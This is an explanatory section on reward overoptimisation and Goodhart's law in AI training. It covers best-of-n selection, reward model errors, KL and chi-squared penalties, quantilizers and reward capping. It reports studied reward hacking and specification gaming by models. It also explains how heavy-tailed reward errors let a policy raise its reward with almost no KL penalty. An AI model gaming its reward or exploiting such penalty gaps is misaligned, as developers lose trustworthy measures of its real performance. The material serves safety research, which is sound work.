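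Other experiments use correct answers instead of a gold model, which removes the doubt about whether V is real. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an existing reward model to select among up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 79.3% | 71.5% |
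| MATH-500, harder maths problems | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning tasks | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues trace many of the bad choices to long answers with a convincing step-by-step layout. One of the highest-scoring answers to a question about laundry set out four numbered steps but used half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400. Choosing from more answers makes it more likely that one looks this thorough but is wrong.

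Such declines do not always occur. *Whether or Where?* reports results for 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved one test of short Python programs. On that test, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32.

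Three others made results worse from the second candidate onwards. By n = 32 they had lost 7.6 points (Nemotron-340B), 16.5 points (Starling-7B) and 17.1 points (InternLM2-7B). This is worse than picking at random, so the error here must depend on V. Wrong programs got the highest scores more often than right ones. It also seems that size alone doesn't prevent this, since Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters.

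These results cover only mild selection, because 32 answers correspond to 2.5 nats. In a separate test with 256 answers to each maths problem, the same study found no statistically clear decline for four reward models that could see both the question and the answer. Yu and colleagues did find one on GSM8K, with other reward models and up to 512 answers. Since both the reward models and the language models differed, we can conclude only that the location of the peak depends on which reward model is paired with which language model, and that a test up to one n doesn't show what happens at a larger n.

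The same drift appears beyond text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as robots choose among more candidate movements, they increasingly select those with over-optimistic scores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an independent check of correctness to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. In some settings, answers whose proxy scores had risen were more likely than answers in general to fail the check.

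### Retraining the proxy as selection proceeds

If a proxy fails because selection has led to unfamiliar answers, developers can collect new judgements on those answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning curve implies for this. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, then

V = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Extra rounds reduce the bend but do not change α, which is consistent with the idea that new data can correct the extremal effect but not ordinary noise. The benefit shrinks with each round, from 0.69βd for the second to 0.41βd for the third and 0.29βd for the fourth.

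Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 70 and 160 million. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, retrained the proxy and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

After one round, V collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats and fell below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergences in every version that restarted from the original language model. The best of these kept the preference data from all earlier rounds. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a small gap between U and V remained after the fourth.

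The levelling off matches Gao's formula, but the experiment isn't a clean test of it, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the original model each time. When they continued from the latest model, average V was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Each round was long enough to push the model well past its peak, and the damage was hard to repair. Shorter rounds might have come closer to the formula.

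KL divergences from the two methods are also hardly comparable. Reaching 200 nats with best-of-n would take about 10⁸⁷ candidates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Heavy-tailed errors could in principle produce all these curves, so it would help to measure the tails directly. Kwa and colleagues tried this with two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha.

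They first gave both models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They then had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens for Starling to score. To judge the tails, they compared the scores with normal and exponential curves and used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest values by the k-th highest and averages the logarithms of the ratios. If the tail follows a power law, the result should settle at a stable value as k changes.

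The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on model-written text also looked roughly normal, and the Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal curve and one outlier. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the model-written text because a language model in training starts from sensible text rather than random tokens.

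Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high scores by changing tokens step by step. After 1,000 steps, the best sequence scored only about 2.6 points above the average for model-written text, and Llama would almost never write it. A model that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would raise its average score by 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. With the same divergence, best-of-n could choose among about 1.7 million answers. If the tail had been heavy enough, the search could have found a sequence with a score so high that using it very rarely would raise the average a lot with little divergence.

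Light-tailed scores are reassuring, but they measure the proxy U, and the theorems concern the error X. Kwa and colleagues had no gold model to estimate the true value V, so they couldn't subtract it from U to find X. They point out that U can have a light tail even when V and X both have heavy ones, if the two largely cancel, though they consider this unlikely. The more serious gap is that even light-tailed errors can do harm if they depend on V.

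Starling is probably an example, because a reward model listed as Starling-7B, apparently the same one, was among those that made Python programs worse from the second candidate onwards. In the same study, the spread of a reward model's highest scores did no better than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help. Someone has to check the answers that received the highest scores to learn whether those scores are errors.

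Picking the best of 16,000 answers also applies much less selection pressure than training can. It corresponds to 8.7 nats, while reinforcement learning can exceed 200. The search reached much further into the tail, but it looked for individual high scores, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Reward can also come from sources other than models like these two. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in the real world. Reward proportional to an agent's trading profits, for instance, would have a much heavier tail than reward from a model trained on preferences, and a single accounting error could outweigh everything else the agent did. Pass-or-fail rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, can't have a heavy tail. But a program that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the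 same reward as one that solves it, so among passing programs the error is largest where V is lowest.

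## How hard to select on an imperfect proxy

Someone selecting on an imperfect proxy can improve the proxy or select less hard. Improving the proxy recovers some of the lost value. Selecting less hard protects against large errors, but gives up true value whenever the errors would have done no harm.

### Better proxies and second proxies

With normal errors, the candidate with the highest proxy score out of n has an expected true value of rz, where r is the correlation between proxy and true value and z is the expected highest score, both values in standard deviations. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 helps as much as finding 150 more candidates when there are 100, and about 70,000 more when there are 10,000. A better proxy therefore helps more when selection is harder. This improvement can be hard to achieve, because it requires cutting the variance of the error by a factor of 2.4.

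Adding a second proxy with an independent error is often the easiest way to raise r. Averaging the two scores works best if the errors are normal, but taking the lower score is much safer if they have heavy tails. Suppose each proxy has an error above 10 in one case out of 1,000, and errors twice as large are eight times rarer. The average of the two errors exceeds 10 in roughly one case out of 4,000, because one error above 20 is enough. The lower score has an error above 10 only when both proxies do, which happens in one case out of a million.

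This protection reduces accuracy only slightly. In the normal example, where each proxy correlates with V at 0.8, the lower of the two scores correlates with V at 0.85, compared with 0.88 for their average.

Neither method helps with errors that the proxies share. If two reward models are trained on the same comparisons and both learn to favor longer answers, both will overrate a long, bad answer. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies may be key to reducing the effects of Goodhart's law, but leave how best to combine them to future work.

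### Drawing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to limit the damage from errors nobody has identified. Her quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the actions in a reference distribution by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The reference distribution might be the actions a person would be likely to take. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the person, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser.

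The safety guarantee follows from one fact. A quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so it takes any action a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's probability in the reference distribution. If the harm C(a) is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × C(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm in the reference distribution)

Suppose one in 10,000 of a person's actions would cause a disaster. A quantilizer with q = 1% would cause one at most 1% of the time, however highly the proxy rates the disastrous actions, while a maximiser might cause one every time.

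Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. But a quantilizer with the same limit gets a higher proxy score. For example, the top 1% of answers score slightly higher on average than the best of 100. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the proxy.

To choose q, we can treat the error X as the hidden harm. Suppose that X is never negative and averages 0.01 in the reference distribution, and that U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average true value of the selected cases is then guaranteed to be at least their average U minus 0.01/q.

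| Fraction kept (q) | Average U | Largest possible average X | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best near q = 3%. Finding that point requires an estimate of the average error in the reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that it is unclear where this estimate, or a trustworthy reference distribution, would come from. Reducing q also seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

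Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes the assumption that X is never negative, extending the guarantee to proxies that understate the true value by at most a fixed amount. If the proxy can understate the true value without limit but overstate it only by a fixed amount, either imitation or full maximisation has the best guarantee. If the error is unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

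Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one of them, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so a system trained on the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the fully optimised systems on all three tasks. On the hopping task, only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 1%, was clearly better than plain imitation, and on the other two tasks quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation.

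One of those two was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee applies to a perfect quantilizer, but these quantilizers learned from limited data. There were only 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% would be about four.

Repeated decisions are a further problem. If a system makes ten decisions in a row and quantilizes each one with q = 10%, a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to 10 billion times as likely as in the reference distribution. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization for choosing a policy that covers many steps.

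Quantilizing also takes a lot of computing power and produces only moderately capable systems. Drawing from the top 1% takes roughly 100 samples per action, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this computing power may be better spent training a larger model. It also argues that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, since the danger and the capability both come from choosing actions that were rare in the reference distribution. One reader replied that it is fairer to compare quantilizers with a maximiser than with the model that supplies the samples. That seems right, but it means that quantilizers suit tasks that a person would sometimes do well enough by chance.

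### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who train language models on a reward model's score often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The system then maximises

E[U] − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. It is meant to keep the model among answers on which the reward model is reasonably accurate.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy has a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence. They take all the answers that score above a very high level t and scale up their probabilities until they total c/t. The other answers keep their relative probabilities. Since each boosted answer scores more than t, together they contribute at least c to the average reward.

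Suppose the probability of a score above t is t^−3, and take t = 1,000,000. The original model writes such an answer with probability 10^−18. The new model does so with probability 10^−5, or once in 100,000 answers. This raises the average reward by at least 10, and by about 15 when we take into account how far the scores exceed a million. The KL divergence is

10^−5 × ln(10^−5/10^−18) + (1 − 10^−5) × ln(1 − 10^−5) ≈ 0.0003 nats

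(The second term leaves out the 10^−18, which is too small to matter.) With a normal distribution, the same divergence could raise the average reward by only 0.024 standard deviations, compared with about 17 in this example.

The change raises the reward but makes the model almost no more useful, since it still behaves normally in 99,999 answers out of 100,000. If V has a light tail, its average can't change much when the KL divergence is tiny. β would have to exceed about 50,000 for the KL penalty to outweigh the gain in reward. Even a β that large doesn't solve the problem, because at t = 10^9 the same gain requires about 700 times less divergence.

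If the errors are light-tailed, optimizing the proxy U under a KL penalty can still raise the true value V. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(U/β) and rescales the result. Since U = V + X, this factor is e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and the error X are independent, V therefore has the same distribution as if the system had been trained directly on V with the same penalty. Loosening the penalty by lowering β then raises the average V without limit, provided V has no upper limit.

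Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light-tailed V and X, which is slightly too broad. If either has an exactly exponential tail, the average of e^(U/β) is infinite when β is small enough, and no best policy exists. The theorem holds for tails thinner than exponential, such as those of the normal distribution.

They also doubt that training would usually find the harmful policies. Other policies also score well, and training might instead increase both the reward and the divergence, which could let V rise. In the example, a model that learned only from its own samples would at first have to write about 10^18 answers to see one that scores above a million.

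In their view, failure is more likely if developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed level. Writing better answers and cheating both use up some of the permitted divergence. Once rare, enormous errors supply most of the reward, the system gains more by making them larger than by improving its ordinary answers.

Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that current reward models have light-tailed scores, but Gao and colleagues found that V falls when selection is hard enough. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the error depends on V, a case their theorem for light tails excludes. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

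### A stricter measure of distance

KL divergence charges little for making a very rare answer much more common, because it depends on the logarithm of the change in probability. The chi-squared divergence depends on the change itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = E_P[P(x)/Q(x) − 1]

where Q is the reference distribution and P is the distribution after selection or training. In the example with t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence was 0.0003, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. For any proxy with a finite standard deviation σ_U, the average reward can't rise by more than σ_U√χ².

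Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee an improvement in true value. Their theorem requires that U and V have a positive correlation r under the reference policy, and that the new policy never does anything that the reference policy would never do. Then

(E_P[V] − E_Q[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(E_P[U] − E_Q[U])/σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²(P‖Q))]

The first term in the brackets is the gain on the proxy, and the second is the largest part of that gain that error could account for. The theorem doesn't require V and X to be independent, and it assumes nothing about their tails beyond finite variance. It therefore covers heavy tails and relationships that change at the extremes.

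Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case. If m is the gain on the proxy in standard deviations, the gain in V is at least

rm − √((1 − r²)(χ² − m²))

We can see why by splitting V into a part that varies linearly with U and a remainder uncorrelated with U. The first part contributes rm. A shift in the distribution can also move the remainder, but moving U uses m² of the χ², which leaves χ² − m² for the remainder.

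Keeping the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each selected case by 1/q, so χ² = 1/q − 1. The table gives both guarantees, in standard deviations of V, for normally distributed U and r = 0.9, next to the actual gain if V is also normal.

| Cases kept | χ² | Guarantee | Exact worst case | Gain if V is normal too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 4 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.58 |
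| Top 5% | 19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| Top 1% | 99 | −1.86 | −1.78 | 2.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 999 | −11.6 | −10.7 | 3.03 |

When selecting less than about the top 4%, neither formula guarantees an improvement. A positive guarantee would require r above 0.96 for the top 1% and above 0.994 for the top 0.1%. Because the second formula is exact, the problem is how little information a correlation contains. With r = 0.9, U leaves 19% of the variance in V unexplained. In the worst case for the top 1%, nearly all of that unexplained variance comes from the selected cases, whose true values are far below the trend.

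The guarantee is therefore too weak for most selectors to use in deciding how hard to select. It is more useful as a reason to penalise chi-squared divergence during training, with a recommended penalty of σ_U√(1 − r²) times the square root of χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with KL penalties in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars were meant to reduce everyone's travel time, but the proxy was average speed. Cars trained without a penalty blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while other drivers waited. The true reward fell from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380. With the best chi-squared penalty it was −1,150, close to the −930 of cars trained directly on the true reward.

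The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was less consistent. In the language model experiment, the original model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic simulation, the best KL penalty beat the best chi-squared one. The results for both penalties use whichever strength gave the highest true reward, which a developer who can't measure V couldn't identify.

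How distance from the original policy was measured mattered more. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in actions was small for this policy, but a penalty on differences in the situations the system reached was much larger. Using the second penalty improved the true reward by about a third compared with the original policy. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

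Liu and colleagues train a system directly against the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Across five environments, their systems did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier penalty. Average rewards were also higher and less variable over a large range of correlations, which is more telling evidence because the method aims to improve the worst case. Liu and colleagues point out that no correlation measured under the reference policy limits how bad the reward can be in situations that policy never visits.

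### Stopping early

Early stopping limits every effect that grows with selection pressure, but it is hard to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues compared early stopping with a KL penalty and found that the two gave about the same gold score at a given divergence, although the penalty gave higher proxy scores.

Khalaf and colleagues show how to find the best n for best-of-n sampling from one batch of answers with known proxy scores and true values, without rerunning the selection for each n. For each n, we can weight every true value in the batch by nu^(n−1), the density of the winner's proxy rank u, and add up the results. The best n is the one with the highest total. Their algorithm assumes the total has a single peak as n varies and solves for it, but calculating the total for every candidate n is safer because there may be several peaks.

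The method needs true values for the answers with the highest proxy scores. With n = 1,000, about 63% of the weight falls on the top 0.1% by proxy, which is ten answers in a random batch of 10,000. Unusual true values for two or three of them could move the estimated peak a long way.

A softer selection rule is an alternative to a smaller n. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λU), so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. By tuning λ on true values, Khalaf and colleagues could reach the peak without the later decline. Soft best-of-n takes as much computing as ordinary best-of-n, because the model still has to write all the candidates.

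Stopping or weakening selection after training doesn't undo what a model has learned. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate at which models gamed their tasks by 32% to 170%. Common countermeasures applied during use did not fully remove the behaviour.

### Capping the reward

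Capping U at some level b gives every case above b the same score. A selector who then chooses at random among the tied cases is a quantilizer, with q equal to the fraction of cases above b. A reader of *When to use quantilization* made a similar connection to pass/fail grading. If teachers earn a bonus only for getting their pupils past a certain score, good teachers can earn it without teaching to the test, so fewer teachers have a reason to do so.

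A cap on rewards also makes the KL penalty effective again. In the earlier example, if rewards are capped at 10, the one answer in 100,000 that had scored above a million adds at most 0.0001 to the average. The cap has to apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues note that if developers apply a bounded function to the average reward instead, a model can still get nearly the maximum from rare, enormous errors, and then reduce its divergence until the model is no better than the original.

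Clipping a proxy can introduce a new error, and how much this matters depends on the tail of V. Developers of systems that play Atari games have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1. A trading system with capped rewards, however, would get the same reward for a large profit as for an enormous one, and no extra penalty for a loss far beyond the cap.

Whether to accept this tradeoff depends on how much we trust very high scores. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that nobody should train AI systems to maximise a fixed reward with a heavy tail, because the result might be a random outcome whose value people had overestimated by "10 trillion points". Another commenter expected both error and true value to have extremely heavy tails, and argued that we can predict almost nothing unless the two are independent. If that is right, a cap could remove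 the best outcomes as well as the worst errors.

### What caution costs

In the normal example with r = 0.8, the top 10% by proxy have an average true value of 1.40 and the top 0.1% have 2.69. A selector who stops at the top 10% to be safe gives up almost half of the possible gain without any benefit.

But you can rarely tell from ordinary data whether you need to stop selecting harder. Suppose one case in 100,000 has an enormous positive error, between 100 and 1,000, and an ordinary true value. The rest follow the normal model. A sample of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones, in which case its errors will look normal and the correlation will be about 0.8.

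| Candidates (n) | Chance that a bad case wins | Average V without bad cases | Average V with bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.59 | 2.57 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3.08 | 2.79 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3.51 | 1.29 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 3.89 | about 0 |

Bad cases cause almost no loss when selecting the best of 1,000 candidates, but a total loss when selecting the best of a million. If someone checks M random cases and finds no bad ones, a standard rule of thumb is that the true rate of bad cases is probably below 3/M. With 10,000 clean checks, the best of 100 candidates has at most about a 3% chance of being a bad case, and the best of 1,000 has at most about a 26% chance. A reasonable default is to select from far fewer candidates than the number of cases checked.

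Checking the highest scores takes much less work. Someone who generated a million candidates and checked only the ten with the highest proxy scores would probably find that nearly all of them were bad. Those ten checks would show that selecting the best of a million is a mistake, while the 10,000 random checks probably found nothing. If the top ten were as good as the normal model predicts, the selector could go on with much more confidence.

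*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that this can't work for general-purpose AI because nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. It recommends that developers stop optimising early and leave a safety margin, or limit the size of the model so that it can't optimise further.

The argument is too strong for tasks where people can judge the results without writing down a formula for V, such as solving maths problems or writing working programs. It is much stronger when the results are hard to judge, or when a single bad choice could do irreversible harm. Trying out the top-scoring options to check them is then dangerous, so it is sensible to give up some true value to stay close to actions that people have already seen work. The argument does not establish how large the margin should be.
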